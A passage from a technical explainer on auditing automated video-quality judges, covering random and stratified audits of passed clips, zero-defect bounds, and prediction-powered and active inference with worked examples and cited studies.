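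Suggestions can also distort later tests of the judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. People often took the suggestions, which changed the overall mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. The same could happen if Anoki used the marks from its assisted round to score the product judge.

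In the main set of discussions, people with suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 for people without them. Part of the difference may come from an extra question they answered about whether the suggestions were helpful. Like Anoki's reviewers, they had to read and assess the suggestions on top of the original task.

### Faster annotation of driving videos

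Assisted review did save time at the carmaker XPeng. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report by the company's GWM Team, describes a generator of driving videos with seven camera views. Before people check a video, a VLM marks possible defects, giving each a category, a range of frames and boxes around the affected parts of the picture. Annotators accept, correct or reject these pre-labels.

The team compared this method with annotation from scratch on 150 generated videos, using the same five annotators. Total annotation time fell from two days to one. The saving is plausible because a good pre-label saves the annotator from tasks such as drawing boxes and finding the start and end of a defect. At Anoki, marking a scene takes only a click or two, so a judge's finding saves the reviewer little effort and adds something to check.

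The XPeng result is hard to assess in detail because the report gives times only in whole days and doesn't specify which method the annotators used first. If they worked on the same videos twice, familiarity could have made the second pass faster.

The team also did not measure the accuracy of the corrected labels against blind labels. It says the final annotations went through its usual quality control, in which reviewers audit a sample. That may catch some mistakes, but the team does not report how many defects annotators missed with and without pre-labels. The study therefore shows that annotators worked faster with pre-labels, but not that the quality of their work stayed the same.

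A separate test compared the VLM's own output with human annotations on 60 videos. The VLM found 71.7% of the camera views that people had marked as defective, and people had marked 73.0% of the views it flagged. When people preferred one of two videos of the same scene, the VLM chose the same one in 20 of 28 cases. Always choosing the video from the newer generator would have matched people's preference in 17.

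These figures describe the VLM's output before annotators correct it. If annotators mostly check the boxes they receive, many of the 28% of defective views the VLM misses could remain unmarked. XPeng also adds the corrected labels to the VLM's training data, so defects that both the VLM and the annotators miss could lead later versions to miss similar ones.

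## Random audits of the clips that triage passed

A team also has to review a random sample of the clips that triage passed, because reviewing more flagged clips can't show how many defects triage missed. If every passed clip has the same chance of selection, the share of defective clips in the sample will on average equal the share among all passed clips, no matter how bad the triage judge is.

If passed clips aren't chosen at random, the team can't scale the count of defects up to the whole collection, because nobody knows what chance a given defective clip had of being picked. Customer complaints reveal only the defects that customers notice and bother to report. A reviewer who picks clips from a page of thumbnails will tend to find defects that show in a still picture. Either method may still turn up more defects per hour than a random draw.

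The people who label the sample shouldn't know that the judge passed the clips. Anoki's reviewers marked far more scenes as defective when they could see the judge's findings, and telling people that the judge found nothing could plausibly have the opposite effect. A simple way to hide the verdict is to mix the passed clips with some flagged ones and show them all in random order.

Those flagged clips also help in estimating recall, which compares the defects in flagged clips with those in passed clips. The comparison is fair only if people applied the same standard to both. If reviewers see findings for the flagged clips but not for the passed ones, the extra defects they mark in the flagged group will make recall look higher than it is.

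### An example with 10,000 scenes

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. They were calculated by applying the error rates that Anoki's product judge had on blind labels to 10,000 scenes, assuming those labels are correct.

The judge flags 4,667 scenes and passes 5,333. It catches 2,167 defective scenes and misses 250, so about 4.7% of the passed scenes are defective. The team doesn't know this and has to estimate it. If it draws 300 passed scenes at random, it should find about 14 defective ones, and 5,333 × 14/300 gives an estimate of 249. The usual 95% margin for *n* reviews of *N* scenes, with a share *p* defective, is:

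1.96 × *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The team would report roughly 250 missed defects, plus or minus about 128. If people find all 2,167 defects in the flagged scenes, recall is between about 85% and 95%.

With only 14 defects in the sample, a symmetrical margin is a rough approximation. Wilson's interval, which suits small counts better, runs from about 150 to 410, so the team should take the possibility of 400 missed defects a little more seriously than the simple margin would imply.

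The audit takes little time compared with the rest of the review. At the pace of Anoki's reviewers without findings, 300 scenes would take a little over three hours and the 4,667 flagged scenes about 48 hours. In practice, single scenes from hundreds of different ads would take longer, because the reviewer has to look at a new set of product photos each time. Watching fewer ads from start to finish would be more convenient, but scenes from one ad show the same product and tend to be wrong together. Three hundred scenes from 65 ads would probably give a less precise estimate than 300 scenes drawn separately, and the formula above would understate the margin of error.

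More reviews narrow the margin slowly. Halving it takes about four times as many.

### Strata and inclusion weights

A judge's scores can make the audit more precise even if nobody trusts them. The team uses the scores to divide the passed clips into strata, draws a random sample from each stratum, and adds up the results:

estimated defects = sum over strata of *N* × *d*/*n*

In each stratum, *N* is the number of clips, *n* the number reviewed and *d* the number of defective clips found. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent formula to estimate how often AI models answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The work doesn't involve video. Choi, Kuai and colleagues form the strata from the models' stated confidence, which they point out doesn't have to be calibrated. Random sampling within each stratum keeps the estimate right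 on average, and the strata help as long as some contain a larger share of wrong answers than others.

Suppose the judge in the example passed 4,000 scenes comfortably, of which 1% are defective, and 1,333 narrowly, of which 15.75% are defective. That makes 40 defective scenes in the first group and 210 in the second, or 250 in all. The team reviews 135 of the comfortable passes and 165 of the narrow ones.

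A comfortable pass now has an inclusion probability of 135/4,000, or 3.4%, so each defective one in the sample represents about 30 defective scenes in the collection. A narrow pass has an inclusion probability of 12.4%, so each defective one represents about 8. If reviewers find one defect among the comfortable passes and 26 among the narrow ones, the weighted estimate is 30 + 210, or 240. An unweighted estimate from the same 27 defects in 300 reviews would be 480, twice as high, because narrow passes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the collection.

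The margin for this design is about 100, compared with 128 for the simple random sample. Without strata, the team would need about 490 reviews to do as well. The general formula for the variance is:

variance = sum over strata of *N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. The factor (1 − *n*/*N*) is included because the reviewed clips are no longer uncertain. The figures of 128 and 100 omit it for simplicity, and including it lowers them to about 124 and 96.

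### Where to spend the reviews

For a fixed total number of reviews, the margin is smallest when the number in each stratum is proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), a rule called Neyman allocation. It gives more reviews to strata that are larger or whose clips vary more, and clips vary most when half of them are defective. In a stratum where almost every clip is clean, one more review will nearly always find another clean clip, so it adds little information. The rule gives the 4,000 comfortable passes fewer reviews than the 1,333 narrow ones.

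| How the team spends 300 reviews | Comfortable passes | Narrow passes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample, no strata | about 225 | about 75 | ±128 |
| In proportion to the size of each stratum | 225 | 75 | ±122 |
| Equally | 150 | 150 | ±100 |
| Neyman allocation | 135 | 165 | ±100 |

Dividing the scenes into strata achieves little by itself. Most of the gain comes from moving reviews to the narrow passes, but moving too many raises the margin again, to about 118 with 60 reviews for the comfortable passes and 240 for the narrow ones. If the team stopped auditing the comfortable passes, it would have no estimate of the 40 defects among them.

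Equal allocation does well here only because the smaller stratum is the more variable one. It did much worse in a text test by Choi and colleagues. They had the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, so they could simulate an audit 5,000 times and compare each estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy with the true figure, 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 when labels were proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

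A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying. The model had given high confidence to most of its answers, so equal allocation put most of the labels in small groups of less confident answers and left few for the high-confidence group, which largely determined the total. A video judge that gives most clips nearly the same score would create the same problem.

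Neyman allocation has a practical difficulty, since the team needs to know the defect rates in order to plan the audit that will estimate them. In the simulation, the researchers could calculate the best allocation from the known answers. For real audits, they describe a method with two stages:

1. Reviewers label a small random pilot sample from each stratum, for example ten clips.
2. The program estimates each stratum's defect rate as (*d* + ½)/(*n* + 1), so that a pilot with no defects doesn't suggest a rate of exactly zero.
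3. It uses these rates to divide the remaining reviews between the strata, and draws new clips at random from those not in the pilot.

The final estimate of defects in a stratum is the number found in the pilot plus an estimate for the remaining clips that is based only on the second sample. Averaging the two samples could bias the result, because the size of the second sample depends on the pilot's results.

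In the example, a likely pilot result is no defects among ten comfortable passes and two among ten narrow ones. The remaining 280 reviews would be split into 168 for comfortable passes and 112 for narrow ones. This gives the comfortable passes more reviews than necessary, but the margin would still be only about 108, so a rough guess at the defect rates is good enough.

### What the unreviewed clips could hide

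Choi and colleagues separate what the labels establish by themselves from what the random draw adds. Suppose reviewers find that 14 of 300 passed scenes are defective. Based on the labels alone, anywhere from none to all of the other 5,033 scenes could be defective, so the total is between 14 and 5,047. This range would be the same if the team had chosen the 300 scenes by hand.

Drawing the scenes at random justifies the much narrower interval. If 2,000 of the passed scenes were defective, a random sample of 300 would contain about 112 of them, and finding only 14 would be practically impossible. This argument doesn't hold if the team chose the scenes by hand or if reviewers skipped those that were slow to load.

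The margin of 128 relies on the sample being large enough for a normal approximation. A more cautious method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, works for any sample size and any defect rate. If *W* is a stratum's share of all the clips in the audit, the chance that the estimated rate is wrong by at least ε is no more than:

2 exp(−2ε² / sum over strata of *W*²/*n*)

With 300 reviews and no strata, this gives a 95% margin of about 418 scenes. That is more than three times as wide, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which half the scenes are defective. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), an audit of whether language models do better on published test questions than on reworded ones, always reports both kinds of interval. For rare defects in video, the worst-case interval will usually be too wide to help with a decision.

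### When the sample contains no defects

A better judge might leave so few defects that reviewers find none in 300 passed scenes. The usual formula then wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. The team should instead calculate how high the defect rate could be before finding none became unlikely. If a share *p* of the scenes is defective, the chance of finding no defects in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% for 300 reviews gives a defect rate of 0.99%, or 53 of the 5,333 scenes. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives approximately the same rate.

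So if reviewers find no defects in an audit of 300 scenes, there could still be up to about 53 missed defects. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than five, they would have to watch about 2,400 of the 5,333 scenes and find none.

A stratum can contain defects even when the audit finds none. If 1% of the comfortable passes are defective, a sample of 135 will contain no defects about a quarter of the time. The estimated defect rate for that stratum would then be zero, but its upper bound would be 2.2%, or 88 defective scenes.

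These bounds assume that reviewers notice every defect in the scenes they watch. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to relax that assumption, though it covers written records of AI agents attempting test tasks, not video. By its calculation, ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more requires about 75 records to be reviewed without finding a flaw if people notice 80% of flaws, and about 120 if an automated scanner detects half. The paper's figures for a limit of 2.5% are too low. For the scanner, it gives 199 records, which fits a limit of 3%, instead of the correct 239.

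In the video example, if reviewers notice only 80% of defects, the upper bound rises from 53 scenes to about 66. Anoki's results suggest this adjustment is worth making, since its blind labellers tended to miss subtle defects.

Reviewers also mark some clean scenes as defective, and this matters more when defects are rare. Suppose they notice 80% of defects and wrongly mark 2% of clean scenes. Among the 5,333 passed scenes, that would mean 200 correct marks and 102 wrong ones, so the audit would estimate about 300 defects. Among the comfortable passes, wrong marks would outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. As Choi and colleagues point out, a larger audit doesn't remove this kind of error. Having a second person check every marked scene removes much of it, but doesn't catch defects that the first person missed. The second check takes little time, since the sample of 300 would contain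 only about 17 marked scenes.

### Equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items

A team that wants to test a judge may also sample from the flagged items instead of reviewing them all. Mohl and colleagues did this with scanners that look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as an answer the agent can read in a file or a broken tool that it needs. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each test, and weighted each record by the inverse of its probability of being selected.

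The table shows the results for scanners that ran on GPT-5.4. Sensitivity means the same as recall.

| Kind of flaw | Caught in the sample | Unweighted share | Weighted sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% | 58% to 84% |
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% | 13% to 51% |
| Task open to guessing | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% | 80% to 100% |
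| Broken tools | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% | 42% to 100% |

The second row shows why the weights matter. The scanner caught 14 of the 20 format flaws in the sample, or 70%, but its weighted recall was only 25%. Most records were unflagged, and the researchers reviewed only a small fraction of those, so each missed flaw in the sample must have stood for about seven times as many records as each caught one.

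Weighting corrects the estimate but doesn't add information to the sample. For broken tools, the interval spans 58 percentage points, and a single missed flaw lowered the estimate from 90% to 74%. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws for each estimate of sensitivity but found at most 62, because flaws were rare. Sampling the two groups equally helped them find more flaws than a random sample would have. But the uncertainty about sensitivity comes largely from unflagged records, so a team that mainly wants to know sensitivity should devote a larger share of its reviews to those records.

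Their graders could also see the scanners' reports. If an empty report made a grader more likely to miss a flaw, the true sensitivities are lower than those in the table.

### One clip from every category

The closest example from generated video is a check on automated labels in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026). The guidance scale is a setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the video. The study tests whether raising it helps when a generator leaves out part of a prompt, such as the snow on a snowy beach or the wave that should flatten a sandcastle. An automated judge labelled every clip a success or a failure, using different questions for each of three types of prompt. To check that these labels were comparable, the researchers ran a second automated judgment on 201 of the clips, using the same question for all of them.

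They aimed to choose one successful clip and one failed clip from each of eight prompt categories in each of 13 sets. Seven of these 208 combinations of set, category and outcome had no clips, which left 201 clips. The two judgments agreed on 74.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.49 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.61).

Taking one clip from each cell is a good way to find where two judgments differ. In the study, the judgments agreed perfectly in some categories, such as prompts that rule out a particular object, and less well where the property is a matter of degree, such as "not aggressive". However, the sample does not directly describe all the clips, because cells of very different sizes count equally.

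Each category in a set has 50 clips. Suppose 48 succeeded and two failed, and one of each is sampled. If the judgments agree on the success but not on the failure, agreement in the sample is 50%. Weighting each sampled clip by the number of clips in its cell makes agreement 48/50, or 96%. If the judgments had agreed only on the failure, weighted agreement would be 4%. Failure rates in the study range from 0% to 100%, so some categories are this lopsided.

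Reweighting therefore means multiplying each clip's result by the size of its cell, assuming the clip was drawn at random from that cell. The estimate would be noisy because a few large cells would dominate it. The variance formula also requires a measure of how much clips vary within a cell, which can't be calculated from one clip per cell. Drawing two or more clips from each of the larger cells would solve that problem.

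Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a second judgment matches 75% of the first judge's failures and 75% of its successes. If half the clips are failures, kappa is 0.50. If only 10% are, agreement is still 75%, but kappa falls to about 0.26. In Kang and Zwicker's study, this effect may be small because close to half of the ordinary clips failed, partly because the prompts were meant to be difficult. A company whose clips are mostly fine would get a very misleading kappa from a sample with equal numbers of good and bad clips.

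Even a correctly weighted figure would measure only the agreement between two automated judgments. No person labelled the 201 clips, and both judgments seem to have used the same commercial model, so they could easily share mistakes. The same cells could be useful for a human audit if the team recorded each cell's size and drew more clips from the large ones.

### Auditing directly or measuring the judge's errors

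A team can also use its human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, then correct the judge's overall result. Choi and colleagues compare this with direct auditing. Let *q* be the share of all answers that a judge accepts, *s* the share of correct answers it accepts, and *a* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true share of correct answers is then:

θ = (*q* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 35% of wrong ones and 80% of answers overall, the true share of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35), or 75%. People need to label only enough answers to estimate the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and the judge can score as many others as the team can afford. But any error in those two rates carries over into the result, and it grows when the rates are close together.

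The researchers calculated how many labels direct random auditing would need, divided by how many the judge-assisted method would need for the same precision:

efficiency = θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *a*)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(*a*(1 − *a*))]²

An efficiency above 1 means that using the judge takes fewer human labels than ignoring it. Eight AI models judged each other's answers on two tests, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model per test. On the text test, only six pairs had an efficiency above 1, and the highest was 1.45. On the test with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the efficiency was 0.25, so correcting Claude's total would take four times as many human labels as ignoring it. When most answers are correct, a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything, but it then barely separates correct answers from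 wrong ones.

With the error rates of Anoki's product judge, the judge-assisted method is about 0.32 times as efficient as direct auditing. If direct auditing needed 300 labels to estimate the share of defective scenes among all 10,000, the judge-assisted method would need about 940.

The formula also favours the judge, because it assumes that judgments are free and unlimited and that the team can collect the right numbers of correct and wrong answers without first searching for them. When the researchers included the cost of running the judge, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. The comparison is also with simple random auditing, and stratified auditing would often be harder to beat.

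These results apply to a method that measures the judge's two error rates separately and uses them to correct its overall acceptance rate. They don't show whether judge scores can help in other ways, for example when the estimate uses the difference between the judge's score and a person's label on each clip in the random sample.

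## Correcting a judge's totals with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses these differences to correct a judge's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method for scientific data, such as predicted protein structures. It works the same way for clips:

1. The judge scores every clip, and a program averages the scores.
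2. People label a random sample of the clips without seeing the scores.
3. The program averages the difference between label and score over the sample and adds it to the judge's average.

In the audit example with 10,000 scenes, the judge flags 46.7% and 24.2% are defective. Suppose the team draws its 300 scenes from the whole collection, not just from the passed scenes, and finds 75 false flags and 8 missed defects. The judge therefore overcounts defects in the sample by 67, or 22.3% of the 300 scenes. Subtracting this from 46.7% gives 24.3%, close to the true 24.2%.

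The judge's bias cancels out because the method subtracts the judge's average over one set of scenes from its average over another. The two sets are the collection and a random sample, and a judge that flags too many scenes raises both averages by about the same amount. A poor judge, even one that answers at random, makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### How much weight to give the judge

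A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for it, simplified here:

estimate = *H* + λ(*J* − *j*)

*H* is the share of the sample that people marked as defective, *J* is the judge's average over all clips, and *j* is its average over the sample. With λ = 0 the program ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it makes the full correction described above. If the share of flagged scenes is higher in the sample than in the collection, the share of defective ones probably is too, and λ determines how far the program lowers the estimate. Over many random samples, *J* − *j* averages zero, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ.

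The choice of λ does affect precision. If the collection is so large that *J* has practically no sampling error, the variance of the estimate is this amount divided by the number of labels:

Var(label) − 2λ Cov(label, score) + λ² Var(score)

It is smallest when λ = Cov(label, score) / Var(score).

Anoki's product judge flagged 56 of the 120 blind-labelled scenes, including 26 of the 29 defective ones. These counts give a variance of 0.183 for the labels and 0.249 for the flags, and a covariance of 0.104 between them.

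| Weight λ | Variance per label | 95% margin with 300 labels, in 10,000 scenes | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (judge ignored) | 0.183 | ±484 | 100 |
| 0.42 (best) | 0.140 | ±423 | 131 |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.224 | ±536 | 82 |

With full correction, the team would do better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. The judge and the labellers disagreed on 33 scenes, more than the 29 that were defective, so the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary more than the human labels do.

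The judge helps when its weight, λ, is set to the best value. About 46.4% of flagged scenes were defective, compared with 4.7% of passed ones, a gap of 41.7 percentage points. A sample with one percentage point more flagged scenes would therefore be expected to have about 0.42 points more defective ones. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the best λ is always the gap between these two defect rates, which is about 0.42 here.

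The last column of the table shows what Martinon and colleagues call the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* × (variance with human labels alone / variance with PPI)

This is the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge. Correcting with the judge's two error rates did worse than direct auditing because that method must use the judge's total in full, while PPI++ can give that total less weight.

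### Catching defects and counting them

Anoki set its judge to put recall first, which helps less with counting defects. The stricter thresholds give different results:

| Judge's setting | Flagged scenes | Defects caught | 100 labels with λ = 1 | Best λ | 100 labels with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56 | 26 of 29 | 82 | 0.42 | 131 |
| Stricter | 21 | 15 of 29 | 113 | 0.57 | 135 |
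| Strictest | 8 | 7 of 29 | 114 | 0.68 | 119 |

The stricter setting misses nearly half the defects but is slightly better for counting them. A team could use the normal setting to send scenes to reviewers and the stricter one to estimate the total. The full score from 0 to 100 would probably help more than either, because a flag doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

All these figures are uncertain because they depend on 120 blind-labelled scenes, and choosing λ on the same scenes probably makes them a little too favourable.

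Martinon and colleagues tested their software library, GLIDE, on 568 conversations between users and AI agents, which experts had marked as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5% risky, while the true share was 52.5%. The researchers then hid all but 100 randomly chosen expert labels and estimated the share again. They did this 1,000 times, with a new random selection each time.

With PPI++, the 100 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 143 labels would have given without the judge. That rose to about 157 when the researchers divided the conversations by subject, such as finance or programming, and gave each group its own λ. The resulting intervals contained the true share about as often as they should have. Intervals based on the judge alone were less than half as wide, but they nearly always missed the true share.

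These intervals rely on a normal approximation, for which Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels, or 50 per group if there are several groups. A team with fewer labels can estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling them.

### Which judge saves the most labels

A team with several judges needs to know which one will reduce labelling most. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is approximately the square of the correlation between human and automated scores when unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones. For Anoki's product judge, the correlation is 0.49 and its square is 0.24, so the team would need about 24% fewer labels for the same precision. Equivalently, 100 labels combined with the judge's scores would give the same precision as 131 labels alone.

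The fraction of labels saved is the square of the correlation, so a judge with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the labels, while one with 0.9 saves 81%. The sign of the correlation doesn't affect the saving, so a judge that reliably gives bad clips higher scores would be just as useful, with a negative λ.

Gao and colleagues studied machine translation and were mainly interested in which of two systems is better. For each source text, they calculated the difference between the two systems' scores, once using scores from people and once using scores from an automated metric. They then calculated the squared correlation between the human and metric differences, and averaged it over all pairs of systems. They call this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

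A team comparing video generators would use clips made from the same prompts. Gao and colleagues found that using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, even with PPI.

The metrics that saved the most labels were often not those that agreed best with people on the overall ranking of systems, so the judge that ranks generators best in published results may not save a team the most labels. The team can check by calculating the squared correlation between a judge's scores and a small set of blind human labels. It would use single clips if it is counting defects, and differences between clips if it is comparing generators.

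### A test on sitcom and TikTok clips

Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, tested PPI on 900 clips of one to six seconds from the sitcom *Friends* and 900 TikTok videos with a median length of about 46 seconds. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. It classified a named character's mood in each sitcom clip as positive, negative or neutral, and chose which of 18 hashtags the creator of each TikTok video had used.

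The judge received 9 or 16 frames arranged in one picture, usually with a transcript. The researchers chose the frames either at equal intervals or around the largest visual changes. A program found these changes by comparing the brightness of neighbouring frames pixel by pixel and how much of each frame was light or dark.

The method of choosing frames made little difference. On the sitcom, accuracy with 16 frames was 58.9% when the frames were chosen around visual changes and 57.1% when they were chosen at equal intervals, which was not a significant difference. On TikTok, equal intervals did slightly better.

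The sitcom judge was most accurate, at 61.0%, when it received only the transcript, but this version got an important comparison backwards. In the human labels, main characters had about 31% higher odds of being negative than supporting characters. In the judge's labels, their odds were about 35% lower, and this result was statistically significant on a standard test.

A highly accurate judge can still produce such a reversal, because its error rates can differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 20% of generator A's clips are defective and 15% of generator B's. If a judge with no false flags catches half of A's defects and 90% of B's, its totals will be 10% for A and 13.5% for B. A team that wants to compare generators should therefore correct the judge's total separately for each one.

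### Correct on average, but with wide margins

Zhu and Gligorić then corrected the results with 100 random human labels, separate from the 100 used to choose the judge's settings. All three 95% intervals for the sitcom contained the reference values from human labels, but they were very wide. The effect for negative mood was 0.27 on the log-odds scale, where zero means no difference between main and supporting characters, and the corrected interval ran from −1.0 to 1.5.

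All three intervals included zero, so PPI had removed the false conclusion but couldn't show that main characters were more often negative. In another test, with 500 labels from a pool of 1,000 clips, the estimates averaged 0.44 and typically varied by 0.20, so a 95% interval would only just exclude zero. The average stayed above the reference value of 0.27 as the number of labels increased, perhaps because the researchers calculated that value from a larger set of clips.

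Hashtag frequencies were easier to estimate. The uncorrected judge assigned the tag for funny videos to 10.7% of the clips, while creators had used it on 5.0%. With 100 labels, PPI estimated 7.0%, and its interval ran from 3.1% to 11.0%. The intervals for all 18 tags contained the true frequencies, with margins of about 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Without the judge, 100 labels would give a margin of about 4.3 points for a tag used on 5% of clips.

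However, the correction moved only nine of the 18 estimates closer to the truth. It moved eight further away and left one equally far off. For home decor, the error grew from 0.7 points to 1.8. PPI replaces the judge's consistent error with random error from a small sample, so it can make a total worse if the judge was already nearly right. The team can't know in advance whether that is the case, but PPI at least gives it a margin of error.

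When the researchers repeated the funny-video estimate with 100 different sets of 100 labels, the estimates averaged 5.19%, compared with a true 5.11% in that pool. The bias had almost disappeared, but single estimates still typically varied by 1.8 points. For the travel tag, only 87% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. With 200 labels, at least 95% of the intervals did so for each of the three tags tested. Zhu and Gligorić suggest about 100 labels for estimating frequencies, but these results support using 200.

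They also found that Gemini identified hashtags for 100 TikTok videos correctly 87% of the time, whether it was given the whole video or one picture containing 16 frames. The picture used 14.8% as many tokens, the units that determine the cost.

This saving may not carry over to generated clips. The picture uses the same resources for a video of any length, so it saves resources only for videos longer than about nine seconds, and many generated clips are shorter. A brief defect may also fall between two frames and be missed, whereas a hashtag's subject is usually visible in many frames.

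### Choosing uncertain clips without losing the total

So far, every clip has had the same chance of a human label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give uncertain items a higher chance and then correct for this. Let *p* be the judge's prediction for a clip, *y* the human label and π the clip's inclusion probability. The estimate is the average, over all clips, of:

- *p* + (*y* − *p*)/π if people labelled the clip
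- *p* if they did not

Dividing by π is the same inclusion weighting used in the stratified audit. When every clip has the same chance of being labeled, this is PPI with full correction. The clips the judge is likely to get wrong add most to the variance, so the aim is to label more of them.

For a yes-or-no label, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 1 when the judge considers both answers equally likely and 0 when the judge is certain. They then mix the resulting sampling probabilities with an equal chance for every item, often half and half, so that no item's chance of being selected is close to zero.

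The audit example shows why mixing matters. Suppose the program replaces the judge's flags with correct defect probabilities, 46.4% for flagged scenes and 4.7% for passed ones. The team has time to review about 300 of the 10,000 scenes.

| How the team chooses scenes | Flagged scenes viewed | Passed scenes viewed | Defects found | 95% margin on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the judge | 140 | 160 | 73 | ±484 |
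| At random, PPI with the best λ | 140 | 160 | 73 | ±423 |
| By uncertainty alone | 269 | 31 | 126 | ±484 |
| Half by uncertainty, half equally | 204 | 96 | 99 | ±391 |
| Flagged scenes only | 300 | 0 | 139 | no valid estimate |

With the mixed rule, reviewers find about a third more defects than with random selection, and the margin of error is the narrowest in the table, so the same reviews can be used for both triage and estimation. Choosing by uncertainty alone finds more defects, but it leaves so few passed scenes that the judge no longer narrows the margin.

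The clips a judge is least certain about aren't always the ones it rates most likely to be defective. If a judge gives a clip a 98% chance of being defective, labelling it adds little to the estimate, but a team that wants to repair defects needs to see it. The team can give every such clip an inclusion probability of 1, so its label counts once. The team can use any selection rule, as long as every clip has a known chance above zero of being selected.

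Zrnic and Candès report saving more than 80% of the labels in their best case, on data such as opinion surveys and protein measurements. The gain was smaller in Martinon and colleagues' test on agent conversations. Choosing which conversations to label by the judge's stated confidence made 100 labels worth about 148, compared with 157 from dividing the conversations by subject.

The method works badly when the judge is confidently wrong. A defective clip with an inclusion probability of 0.1% adds almost 1,000 defects to the estimate if it is sampled, and if it isn't, the sample contains no sign that such clips exist. In the example above, the equal half of the rule keeps every probability at 1.5% or more, so no label counts more than about 67 times.

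Later work tries to reduce this problem. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to overly noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026) make the same criticism in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. Their method learns from the data how strongly the uncertainty scores should influence which items are labeled. They tested it on medical images, social science data and proteins, but not on video.

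### Labels that break the correction

PPI can't correct for a sample that triage chose without known probabilities. Suppose Anoki used human labels only from flagged scenes. The judge's defect rate among these scenes is 100% and the human rate is 46.4%, so the human rate minus the judge's is −53.6 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's overall rate of 46.7% gives −6.9%, an impossible share of defective scenes. Most mistakes of this kind are harder to notice because the result is plausible.

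Weights can correct for unequal chances of selection only if the team records those chances before the review. The team also needs a new labelled sample when there is a new generator or a new version of the judge, as it does with a conformal threshold.

Labels influenced by the judge cause a less visible error. Some labels in the assisted reviews by Agarwaal and colleagues may have been influenced this way. Suppose the 120 blind labels are correct, but reviewers who see the judge's findings accept half of its 30 false flags. They would then mark 44 scenes as defective instead of 29, and PPI would estimate the defect rate at about 37% instead of 24%.

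When people copy the judge's mistakes, they appear to agree with it, which would also make the estimate look more precise. With the best λ, the variance per label would fall from 0.140 to 0.115, and 100 labels would seem as informative as about 200. The program would then report a narrower margin around the wrong total, and a larger sample would narrow the margin further without correcting the total.
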